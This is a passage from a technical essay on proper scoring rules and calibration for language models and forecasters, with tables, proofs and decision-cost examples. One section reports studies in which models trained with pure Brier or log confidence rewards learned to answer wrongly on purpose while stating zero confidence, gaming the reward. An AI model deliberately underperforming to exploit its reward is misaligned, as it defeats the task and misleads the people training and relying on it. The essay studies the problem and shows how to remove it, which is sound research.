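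Developers usually deal with the problem after training, by sampling only from the most likely tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues connect this practice to the low-rank output layer. They prove that discarding every token whose predicted probability is below a suitable threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a true probability above zero.

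### Replacing log loss

In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained language models with the Brier and spherical rules instead of log loss. They applied the rules separately at each token to avoid the impossible sum over whole texts. They changed no other training settings and reported better generated text, including from LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those two models had already been pretrained with log loss, so the result supports switching rules late in training but doesn't show what a large model trained from the start under the Brier rule would report.

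Most newer alternatives to log loss are not proper scoring rules. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Gaotang Li, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with several losses based on q, the probability given to the correct token, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. In domains where the model was already strong, losses such as −q and −q¹⁰ beat log loss. Log loss did better where the model was weak, and in between no loss was consistently best.

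Neither of the two alternatives is proper. Under both −q, which is the linear rule, and −q¹⁰, the best report after "The lift went" is 100% for "up". With three or more outcomes, the log rule is the only smooth, strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability given to what happened, apart from harmless changes of scale and constant. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's log penalty by the token's current probability, treated as a constant, which gives exactly the gradient of the linear rule.

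These improper objectives can still be useful. A strong model fine-tuned on long, noisy solutions may do better if training ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability, much as the robust fits ignored the faulty sensor. But higher benchmark accuracy under an improper objective doesn't show which proper rule gives better probabilities.

We can't tell from falling pretraining loss how limited today's models still are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the log loss of its base models on its own code. The evaluator METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Log loss is entropy plus divergence. If the test text and the context shown to the model stay the same, the entropy is fixed, so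 the whole fall is in divergence. But nobody knows the entropy of code, so nobody knows how much divergence is left. A loss of 0.5 per token could be 0.45 of entropy and 0.05 of divergence, in which case the choice of scoring rule could hardly matter any more. It could also be 0.2 of entropy and 0.3 of divergence, and then the choice might still matter.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for correct answers only, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q and added a Brier term. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

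y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the expected reward.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions had one or both of the needed paragraphs removed, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration improved greatly. The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into ten bins by stated confidence. Lower is better for both.

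| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier | Six other datasets: calibration error | Six other datasets: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward alone | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier, log loss | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Separate classifier, Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Correctness-plus-Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

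On mathematics problems, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The two middle rows test the scoring rule more cleanly because both classifiers began as the same 7-billion-parameter model and graded answers from the same finished model, which they could not influence. On HotpotQA the rules gave nearly the same results, as expected if a model this large can express most of what it needs to. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier trained with log loss did better even on the Brier score. Best expressible reports cannot explain that difference, because the training loss never included those datasets. Log loss may have a consistent advantage when the questions change, or the difference may be luck in a single pair of runs.

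### When the model controls the event

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also trained models with the Brier or log score as the only reward, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Under either rule, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered at most three in ten thousand questions correctly on every dataset.

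If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward under a pure Brier rule is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 50% and −0.09 at p = 90%. A model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward, because it correctly forecasts that its answer is wrong. The log rule has the same flaw. Propriety ordinarily assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, but here the model's own answer determines the outcome.

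A large enough reward for correctness fixes this. Let f(c) be the total reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). As p rises, the expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because the honest report is already the best one and small adjustments to it have no first-order effect. Under a proper rule, f never falls with confidence and g never rises, so the difference f(p) − g(p) is smallest near zero confidence. If a correct answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one near zero confidence, the model never gains by lowering its chance of being right.

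Tan and colleagues show that the confidence term does not have to be bounded, contrary to what Damani and colleagues had concluded. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident error is unbounded, but it meets their condition because both values are zero at c = 0. The ordinary log reward fails the condition because it heavily penalizes a correct answer given with very low confidence.

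Their version of HotpotQA always removes two of the ten sources. Both are irrelevant for easy questions, one is relevant for medium questions, and both are relevant for hard ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen answered these shares correctly:

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
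| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 64.8% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The third and fourth rewards reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as we would expect if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy might miss this pattern.

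Models do not always learn to exploit the loophole. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, training with the third and fourth rewards brought accuracy down to almost zero. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, training with the third reward left accuracy on hard problems at 31.9%, against 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone, although the model could have earned a higher reward by getting most of them wrong.

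The log rule's shape did not cause the collapse. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and treated the lowest confidence the model could state as 1/202. With these two changes, a correct answer always received a higher reward than a wrong one, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness reward on every dataset. Limited capacity did not cause the collapse either, since a model that could state every probability perfectly would have the same incentive to fail.

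### A range of tilted weights

Tan and colleagues then compared rewards that give a model no incentive to fail but differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. All are strictly proper except the plain correctness reward, whose weight is zero everywhere. The weight functions here equal f′(c)/(1 − c). For the "Overconfidence-k" rewards, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + kc), which falls as confidence rises. For the "Underconfidence-k" rewards, it is proportional to 1/(1 + k − kc), which rises with confidence. The Brier reward has a constant weight, and the "Brier-log hybrid", whose penalty is unbounded, has weight 1/(1 − c).

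For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the third column below gives the expected loss from stating 90% divided by the loss from stating 50%.

| Reward | Weight proportional to | Cost of 90% ÷ cost of 50% | Actual weight at c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | no cost for either | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(1 + 1000c) | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4c) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
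| Overconfidence-1 | 1/(1 + c) | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Correctness + Brier | constant | 1 | 2 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1/(2 − c) | 1.23 | 3.0 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(5 − 4c) | 1.65 | 4.8 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − c) | 2.77 | 10 |

Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Google's small Gemma 4 E2B were all trained on the modified HotpotQA. Qwen 2.5 was also trained on BigMath, DeepMath-103K and the original HotpotQA, and Qwen 3 was also trained on DeepMath-103K. Bias is accuracy minus average stated confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence.

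The bias generally moved in the predicted direction. Models trained with the correctness reward were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the reward moved toward the hybrid. "Underconfidence" is relative here, since on BigMath the models trained with the Brier and hybrid rewards were both well calibrated. Qwen 3 did not follow the trend on DeepMath-103K. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its many answers in an invalid format, which distorted its accuracy and therefore its bias.

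### What else could cause the shift

Under every strictly proper reward in the table, a model that can state its true chance of success does best by reporting it. The models chose a whole number from 0 to 100, but Tan and colleagues prove that such a scale moves the best report no further than a neighbouring number, so rounding cannot produce a sizeable bias. They suggest that tilted rewards may matter when a model has limited capacity or training is difficult, but their experiment does not separate these two explanations.

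I expect unfinished training would produce much the same pattern, as the last column of the table implies. Language models tend to start out overconfident. The reward for lowering a stated 90% that is too high is proportional to the weight near 90%, and that weight rises with each step down the table. If every run stopped early, the models at the top would have corrected the least and would remain the most overconfident, even if none of them were limited. The runs lasted 500 steps for Qwen 2.5, 150 or 200 for Qwen 3, and only 60 for Gemma. Longer runs would help distinguish the explanations, because the gaps should close if training was unfinished and persist if the models cannot do better.

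The hybrid reward gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, but training with it cut Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath-103K from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy questions and from 39.4% to 22.6% on medium ones, which suggests a problem with training. One possible reason is that the hybrid reward only weakly encourages improvement on questions the model usually gets wrong. At a 10% chance of success, a small increase in that chance raises the expected reward about a tenth as much as under the correctness reward, and half as much as under correctness plus Brier. The rewards therefore differ in how strongly they encourage good answers as well as in how they grade confidence.

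Noise is another possible explanation. The training compared eight sampled answers per question. If each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the share correct in a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Much of this noise should average out over many questions. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, as one common form of the method does, can also cause overconfidence, but Tan and colleagues removed that step.

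Noise in the stated number can interact with the weight. Suppose the model's confidence varies around a centre c with variance σ², because the program samples it. The best centre solves

(c − p) w(c) + σ² w′(c) ≈ 0,

so it lies about σ² w′(p)/w(p) below the truth. With p = 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the hybrid reward favours a centre about 3 points too low and Overconfidence-1000 one about 1.4 points too high. The Brier centre doesn't move. This would be a real effect of the rule on a model that cannot hold its report steady, though further training might also make the report steadier.

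The small size of the models may contribute too, but size alone is a poor guide. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state confidence under a Brier loss. If the model gives probability rᵢ to stating the number i on a scale from 0 to N, and y records whether its answer was right, the loss is

Σ rᵢ (y − i/N)².

Averaging the Brier penalty over the numbers the model might state means the best strategy is always to state the number nearest the true chance. A log version would not have this property on a coarse scale, because the points where the best answer switches from one available number to the next are not halfway between them.

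With the same rule and similar training, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a different version of the same Qwen model to 0.03. The question sets differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the training behind the 0.42 probably failed to reach the best report a Qwen model of that size could express.

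### Typed-decision models

A typed-decision model returns a probability for each answer the caller lists and writes no text, so it cannot change which answer is right. This avoids the problem of deliberate failure. The company TypeSafe AI popularized the format with its commercial model Jev. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that TypeSafe describes the training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the method.

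Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tested a reward that could serve this purpose. The model samples an option a from its own report q and receives d_a − q_a, where d_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training treats the reward as a fixed number, so the expected update follows

Σ q_a (d_a − q_a) ∇ln q_a = Σ (d_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − d_a)².

The middle step uses q_a ∇ln q_a = ∇q_a. The reward therefore trains the model under the Brier rule, but with sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues point out that when the correct labels are known, training directly on a proper rule reaches the same optimum without the noise.

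SanSi can spend different amounts of computation on a question, because it passes its input through the same 24 layers up to eight times and gives a report after each pass. Gan and colleagues trained it in three ways: with log loss plus Brier loss, with log loss alone, and with the reward above after 200 steps of the combined loss. They tested each version on 10,027 questions and averaged over three runs:

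| Training | Accuracy, 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | Calibration error, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log + Brier | 58.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 0.093 |
| Log only | 58.8% | 67.1% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 0.104 |
| Brier-equivalent reward | 58.1% | 66.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 0.076 |

Going from one pass to eight raised accuracy by about 13 points, while changing the training changed it by at most 0.7 points. Training had a larger effect on the probabilities. The model trained with the Brier-equivalent reward had the lowest calibration error, but it also gave a firm answer to 21.6% of the questions whose key evidence was missing, compared with 17.5% for the combined loss and 20.0% for log loss alone.

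Most of SanSi's calibration error does not come from a limit on what it can express. When Gan and colleagues divided the scores of the version trained with the combined loss by a single number fitted on separate data, its calibration error fell from 0.093 to 0.026. SanSi already has an adjustable scale for each pass, so it could have produced these less certain reports without the correction. Before the correction, the error was 0.048 on new questions from the training sources and 0.149 on harder or reworded versions of familiar types. The model had learned a level of certainty that suited its training questions and applied it to questions where it was wrong more often.

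SanSi comes closest to varying capacity and scoring rule together, but all its passes share the same parameters and train together, so a report after one pass does not come from a separately trained, weaker model. It also has no supervised run with the Brier rule alone and no spherical run. *Beyond Log Likelihood* compares objectives across strong and weak models, but its alternatives are improper and its results are about accuracy. The three models in Tan and colleagues' study differ in family, training length and output format as well as size. None of these experiments trains models of several sizes on the same data under the log, Brier and spherical rules until each stops improving, which would be necessary to see a best expressible report change with the rule.

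## What the errors cost people who act on the reports

Someone who can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cost them L does best to pay when the event's probability exceeds C/L. If they rely on a reported probability, they make the wrong choice only when C/L lies between the report and the true probability p. The mistake then costs them |pL − C| on average.

### Protecting a machine and its backup

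Learners that had to treat the failures of a machine part and its backup as independent reported a 1.0% chance of a double failure under the log rule, 0.51% under the Brier rule and 0.34% under the spherical rule. The true chance was 5%. If the owner can rent a standby machine for 1 unit of money, and a double failure without one costs 150, renting lowers the expected cost when the chance of a double failure is above 1/150, or 0.67%. Only an owner who relies on the log learner would therefore rent the standby. Owners who rely on the other two learners would go without it and lose an average of 7.5, which is 5% of 150.

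The log report can be safer than the others but still lead to the wrong decision. If a double failure costs 50, the threshold is 2%, and all three owners go without. They lose 2.5 on average, when each should have paid 1.

| Cost of a double failure | Right choice | Log user | Brier user | Spherical user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | go without | go without | go without | go without |
| 20 to 100 | rent | go without | go without | go without |
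| 100 to 195 | rent | rent | go without | go without |
| 195 to 291 | rent | rent | rent | go without |
| Above 291 | rent | rent | rent | rent |

The largest avoidable loss also differs between the reports. It occurs just below the point where each owner would start renting, and is 4.0 with the log report, 8.7 with the Brier report and 13.6 with the spherical report.

For more common failures, the order reverses and the log user does worst. Exactly one part fails 10% of the time, but the learners report 18%, 13% and 11%. Suppose a repair crew on call costs 1 and saves 7 whenever exactly one part fails. The crew saves only 0.7 on average, so it isn't worth hiring. Owners hire it if the reported probability is above 1/7, or about 14%, so only the log user does, losing an average of 0.3 each time. That is much less than the 6.5 that the other two owners waste when a double failure costs 150,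 but the log user may face many more decisions about ordinary failures than about disasters.

### What a low log loss guarantees

This machine is one invented case, but there is a more general argument for log loss. A learner with a small log divergence must also have small Brier and spherical divergences. For yes-or-no questions, each rule's divergence is the integral of |c − p| w(c) over the probabilities c between the report and the truth, where p is the true probability and w is the rule's weight function. If one rule's weight is never more than K times another's, its divergence is never more than K times the other's.

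The Brier weight divided by the log weight is 2c(1 − c), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.5. The same ratio for the spherical weight is c(1 − c)(1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2), which also peaks at 50%, at 0.71. Therefore

D_Brier ≤ 0.5 D_log and D_spherical ≤ 0.71 D_log.

In the pump example, the log learner had an average log divergence of 0.071, which guarantees a Brier divergence of at most 0.035 and a spherical divergence of at most 0.050. The actual Brier and spherical divergences were 0.018 and 0.020.

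A small Brier or spherical divergence does not guarantee a small log divergence, because the log weight divided by either of the other weights grows without limit near 0% and 100%. If the true chance is 1% and the report is one in a billion, the Brier divergence is only 0.0001, but the log divergence is 0.15 and keeps growing as the report gets smaller. On yes-or-no questions, the ratio of the spherical weight to the Brier weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.41, so a learner that does well under one of these two rules cannot do very badly under the other.

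Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove an upper bound on the divergence of a class of scoring rules for yes-or-no outcomes. The rule must be strictly proper and smooth, and it must assign no penalty to a perfect forecast. The penalty for each outcome must also be convex in the report (its curve never bends downward). The rule's divergence is then at most C times the log divergence, for any C above half the rule's weight at 50%.

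Convexity matters because it limits how fast the weight can change:

−1/c ≤ w′(c)/w(c) ≤ 1/(1 − c).

As the probability falls from 50% toward 0, a weight that obeys this limit can rise no faster than w(½)/(2c), and the mirror image holds toward 100%. The log weight rises at least as fast, so a fixed multiple of it stays above the other weight. For the Brier rule, the theorem requires C to be above 1, twice what the direct comparison of weights requires. It needs the larger constant because it also covers lopsided rules, such as the one with weight 1/c, for which a smaller constant would fail.

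The spherical rule fails the convexity condition at every probability below 36% or above 64%. Its w′/w is 3(1 − 2c)/(1 − 2c + 2c²). When c is near zero, this is close to 3, but the condition allows at most 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the bound of 0.71 still holds because comparing the two weights directly doesn't require convexity.

Painsky and Wornell also tried the idea on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The forecasters had an infinite log loss because they had reported a 0% chance of rain several times when it then rained. Painsky and Wornell passed each forecast through a two-parameter logistic formula fitted by log loss to January data. The log loss fell to 0.234, while the Brier score, which Australia's weather service uses internally, hardly moved, from 0.0676 to 0.0675. Removing the zeros helped anyone who would take precautions at a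 very low chance of rain. The service also counts errors at a threshold of 35%, and that error rate rose slightly, from 8.98% to 9.01%. It rained in 9% of the cases, so never forecasting rain would have produced about the same error rate.

### Decisions with many possible outcomes

With more than two outcomes, bounding the user's loss directly is simpler. Suppose every action has a loss between 0 and 1 for each outcome. Let a be the best action under the report q, and b the best action under the true probabilities p. Let dᵢ be the loss from a minus the loss from b when outcome i happens. The user's regret, the average extra loss from choosing a instead of b, is Σ pᵢdᵢ.

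1. Under the report, a looks at least as good as b, so Σ qᵢdᵢ ≤ 0.
2. Subtracting this sum from the regret cannot make it smaller, so the regret is at most Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)dᵢ.
3. Each dᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so the regret is at most Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that (Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|)² ≤ 2D_log.

Together these give

regret ≤ √(2D_log).

Unlike this bound, the corresponding bound for the Brier rule depends on the number of outcomes, m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ √(m D_Brier), so the regret is at most √(m D_Brier). For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the Brier bound rules out no possible regret unless the Brier divergence is below 0.000008.

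A report can have a small Brier divergence and still mislead people who bet on it. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 equally likely tickets, and a learner reports 0.2% for each odd-numbered ticket and zero for the rest. The Brier divergence is only 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001, but anyone who believed the report would bet heavily on an odd number winning and would lose half the time. The log divergence is infinite because the report gives zero probability to tickets that can win.

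Log loss also limits the Brier loss, however many outcomes there are. Painsky and Wornell's general theorem implies that the Brier divergence is at most about twice the log divergence. For lists of probabilities that add up to one, Pinsker's inequality tightens the bound to the log divergence. Painsky and Wornell also simulated limited learners by requiring reports on a three-outcome question to stay a set distance from the truth. The report with the smallest log divergence also did well under the Brier score.

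The guarantee is weak when the learner is badly limited. The log learner's report on the machine and its backup has a log divergence of 0.063, so the bound on regret is √0.126, or 35% of the worst loss. If a double failure costs 150, the bound allows a regret of 53, although an owner who never rents the standby loses only 7.5 on average. The Brier and spherical reports have log divergences of 0.073 and 0.089, which give bounds of 38% and 42%. The three bounds are close together, even though only one of the reports leads to the right decision.

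To keep regret below 1% of the worst loss, the log divergence has to be below 0.00005. Users can seldom tell whether the divergence is that small, because the log loss they measure also includes the entropy.

### The case against the log rule

Under the log rule, a single bad record can have a large effect. Suppose a clerk wrongly records a failure to which a forecaster had given a chance of one in a million. The log penalty is 13.8, which adds 0.014 to the average over 1,000 forecasts, while the average yes-or-no Brier score rises by 0.001. A forecaster can limit this penalty by never reporting less than, say, 0.1%, but then everyone with a threshold below 0.1% gets a warning every day, whatever the true chance is.

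The log rule can also cause false alarms without any bad data. A log learner that could report only (50%, 50%, 0%) or equal chances for all three outcomes chose equal chances, although the true chance of the third outcome was 1%. Suppose protection against that outcome costs 1 and the outcome would cause a loss of 5. A person in this position should not buy protection, but one who relies on the log learner pays 1 each time to avoid an average loss of 0.05.

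Some forecasters deliberately accept false alarms. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that forecasting a rare event too often can be justified when missing it is costly, as with fog at airports, and that squared-error scores penalize such forecasts harshly. This is a good argument for issuing warnings freely but a weaker one for inflating probabilities, because users already account for the cost of a miss when they set their thresholds. An airport with a threshold of 2% will act on an honest report of 3%. Raising the report to 20% would not change the airport's decision, but it would mislead users with higher thresholds.

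Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare theories by how well they predict experimental results. Selten objects that the log rule lets a few rare cases dominate the comparison. A theory that predicts nearly every choice well can lose to a vague one because it gave a tiny probability to something that happened once. Selten proves that the quadratic rule is the only one with four desirable properties, apart from changes of scale and constant. Bickel explains one of these, neutrality, as a symmetry: reporting q when the truth is p must lower the expected score as much as reporting p when the truth is q.

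The log rule penalizes understating a small probability more than overstating it by the same amount. Reporting 0.01% when the truth is 1% has a log divergence of 0.036, while reporting 1% when the truth is 0.01% has a log divergence of 0.0095. The Brier divergence is the same in both cases.

Neutrality between two competing theories doesn't suit most people who act on a forecast, though it seems fair when nobody knows which theory is right. Suppose protection costs 1 and a disaster costs 1,000. If the true probability of disaster is 1% and the report is 0.01%, the user goes without protection and loses 10 on average instead of 1. If the two numbers are swapped, the user pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. The first mistake wastes 9 and the second 0.9. The Brier rule penalizes them equally only because it gives every threshold the same weight.

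Selten's worry about rare cases is better founded when the record is short. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and two forecasters report 0.1% and 0.01% on each of 1,000 occasions. There is a 37% chance that the event never happens, in which case the log rule ranks the 0.01% forecaster first, although that forecaster is worse. If the event happens at least once, the log rule ranks the 0.1% forecaster first. The Brier rule gives the same ranking in each case. The differences between the two forecasters' Brier scores are so small that the scores on other questions would usually hide them, so switching to the Brier rule makes the rare event matter less without making the comparison more reliable.

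Defenders of the log rule usually argue from locality, which does not show that log-trained reports lead to better decisions. A rule is local if its penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log rule from locality, strict propriety and the requirement that scores add up across forecasts. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that locality singles out the log rule without the usual assumption that the rule is smooth. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* adds that nonlocal rules can produce "unfortunate" evaluations. Locality is attractive for judging a contest after the fact, but the machine's owner relies on the reported chance of a double failure every day, including the days when nothing fails.

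### Rankings that depend on the rule

The choice of rule also affects which forecaster people decide to trust. Patton proves that all strictly proper rules rank two forecasters the same way if both use models of the right form, neither model has estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may reverse from one proper rule to another.

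The last condition means that even two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank differently for people with different thresholds. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and both forecasters are calibrated. The first says 20% on half of all days and 40% on the rest. The second says 87% on one day in twenty and 27% on the rest. A person with a threshold of 30% is better off with the first, who distinguishes between days that the second lumps together at 27%. A person with a threshold of 50% is better off with the second, because the first never reports a chance high enough to make them act.

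This is a problem for anyone who chooses an AI forecaster by a single leaderboard score. If a leaderboard used the Brier rule to grade the three learners that forecast the machine's failures, then with enough data the Brier learner would score 0.2727, the spherical learner 0.2735 and the log learner 0.2764, where lower is better. The log learner would come last, although it is the only one whose forecasts lead the owner to rent the standby when a double failure costs 150. A log-loss leaderboard would put it first, which would mislead the owner when deciding about the repair crew.

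Patton shows a similar reversal in simulated stock returns with a long tail of losses. One forecaster reported a normal curve with the variance of the previous 100 days' returns, and the other reported the actual distribution of those returns. Patton scored both over 10,000 days with weighted versions of CRPS, the rule that compares cumulative probabilities. The normal curve scored better when the weights were even or emphasised gains. When the weights strongly emphasised losses, the distribution of past returns scored better because it included some of the long tail that the normal curve left out.

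Patton uses real data from 136 quarters between 1982 and 2016 to compare a survey of professional forecasters with the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. Both surveys forecast average inflation, which has its own family of consistent losses. The professionals did slightly better under squared error, but the consumers did better under losses that put enough extra weight on high inflation. Among individual professionals, the ranking of forecasters 20 and 506 reversed under a loss close to squared error, while forecaster 510 beat forecaster 506 under every loss Patton tried.

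Ehm and colleagues repeated the comparison of the two surveys with 129 quarters of data. They also found that the professionals did better at low inflation thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers had better matched the high inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the reversal could be noise, and the data do not establish that either survey is better for anyone.

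The three rules often rank forecasters very similarly. Bickel analysed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four answers. For total scores, the rank correlation was 0.991 between the quadratic and log rules and 0.992 between the spherical and log rules. In an older experiment that Bickel describes, 72 people forecast share prices, and the correlation between the quadratic and log rankings was lower, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 across ten sessions. The Stanford students knew that the log rule would decide their grades, so they had good reason to avoid very small probabilities. The older experiment used the quadratic rule, which may help explain why its rankings agreed less. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the top two forecasters can swap places, and a buyer is usually choosing between those two.

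### Checking every threshold

One forecaster dominates another if it scores at least as well under every proper rule. For yes-or-no questions, this means that its curve in a Murphy diagram, the graph of average loss against decision threshold, is never above the other's. To draw the curves from past forecasts and outcomes:

1. Choose a threshold c between 0 and 1.
2. For each past question, charge the forecaster c if the report was above c and the event did not happen, and 1 − c if the report was at or below c and the event did happen. Otherwise charge nothing.
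3. Average these charges over all the questions, and plot the average above c.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds, and draw a curve for each forecaster.

The two charges are the fisherman's losses from a false alarm and from a miss. The area under a curve is half the forecaster's yes-or-no Brier score. Weighting each part of that area by w(c) gives other proper scores. The curves can jump only at probabilities that the forecasters reported and are straight in between, so a program needs to check only those points and the values just below them.

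Often, neither of two forecasters dominates the other. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten invented forecasters, modelled on participants in an online forecasting project, who each gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. One forecaster had the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but another was best for people with thresholds between 2% and 4%.

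Forecasts of US recessions gave a clearer result. Over 186 quarters, professional forecasters' probabilities for the current quarter had lower average loss at every threshold than those of a statistical model based on interest rates. The confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds, so the evidence that the professionals' forecasts are better is strongest for people who would prepare for a recession even when it is unlikely.

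With more than two outcomes, a user needs a separate diagram for each event that matters. For double failures of the machine, the log learner's curve is never above the other two, and it is below both at thresholds between 0.51% and 1.0%. For days when exactly one part fails, the spherical learner's curve is never above the others. If one diagram combined both kinds of question, the curves would cross.

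*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) gives conditions under which one forecaster dominates another. If both are calibrated, one dominates exactly when its reports are more spread out, in the sense that they could have come from adding further information to the other's. A calibrated forecaster who says 10% on half of all days and 50% on the rest therefore dominates a calibrated forecaster who says 20% on half and 40% on the rest, even if they use different instruments. Spread alone does not make reports better, because adding random noise to good reports also spreads them out. The paper also shows that one uncalibrated forecaster can still dominate another, so a misspecified learner can sometimes be the better choice for everyone.

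A curve drawn from a short record can be lower by chance, and people who follow a leaderboard as results come in are likely to stop and declare a winner when the gap looks large. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this habit and found that common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% could wrongly reject the null hypothesis up to 15% of the time. Their alternative is like a series of bets against the claim that an established forecast is at least as good as its rival at every threshold. If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often anyone looks at the results. This method usually needs more data than a standard test to detect a real difference, though in a case study of rain forecasts both methods led to the same conclusions.

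## Matching the rule to its use, or loosening the limit

When a limited learner's reports under the log or Brier rule do not suit the people who rely on them, a designer can write a scoring rule for the decision at hand, correct the reports after training, widen the set of reports the learner can express, or train one predictor for many users. These remedies need different amounts of data and help different people.

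In the loan example, the learner can adjust only b. Under the log rule, it reports a 9.2% chance of default for safe loans and 42.8% for risky ones, when the true chances are 2% and 50%. Suppose one lender should refuse any loan with a chance of default above 5%, and another, who charges more interest, should refuse any above 30%. Using the log reports, the 30% lender decides correctly on every loan, but the 5% lender wrongly refuses the safe loans too.

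### Writing a rule for one decision

To build a proper rule for yes-or-no questions, choose a weight function w(c) that is large at the thresholds that matter, then add up the losses to get the penalty s₁ if the event happens and s₀ if it doesn't:

s₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from c = q to 1

s₀(q) = ∫ c w(c) dc, taken from c = 0 to q

The weight w(c) = 1/c stresses low thresholds, and it gives

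s₁(q) = q − 1 − ln q and s₀(q) = q.

If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected penalty is p(1 − 1/q) + (1 − p) = 1 − p/q. This is zero only at q = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Elliott and colleagues use it to represent people for whom a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The penalty for a miss has no upper limit, while the penalty for a false alarm never exceeds 1.

A designer who knows the threshold more exactly can use a narrower weight. Buja and colleagues recommend the weight function c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), with α and β positive. Its mean is α/(α + β), and raising both in proportion narrows it around that point. Hand and Vinciotti had reached a similar method in *Local versus Global Models for Classification Problems* (2003). They fitted a logistic model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to cases whose current report was near the threshold. Buja and colleagues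 showed that this amounts to training under a proper rule whose weight function is a bell curve around the threshold.

For the loans, the best reports are:

| Weight function | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| (Truth) | 2% | 50% |
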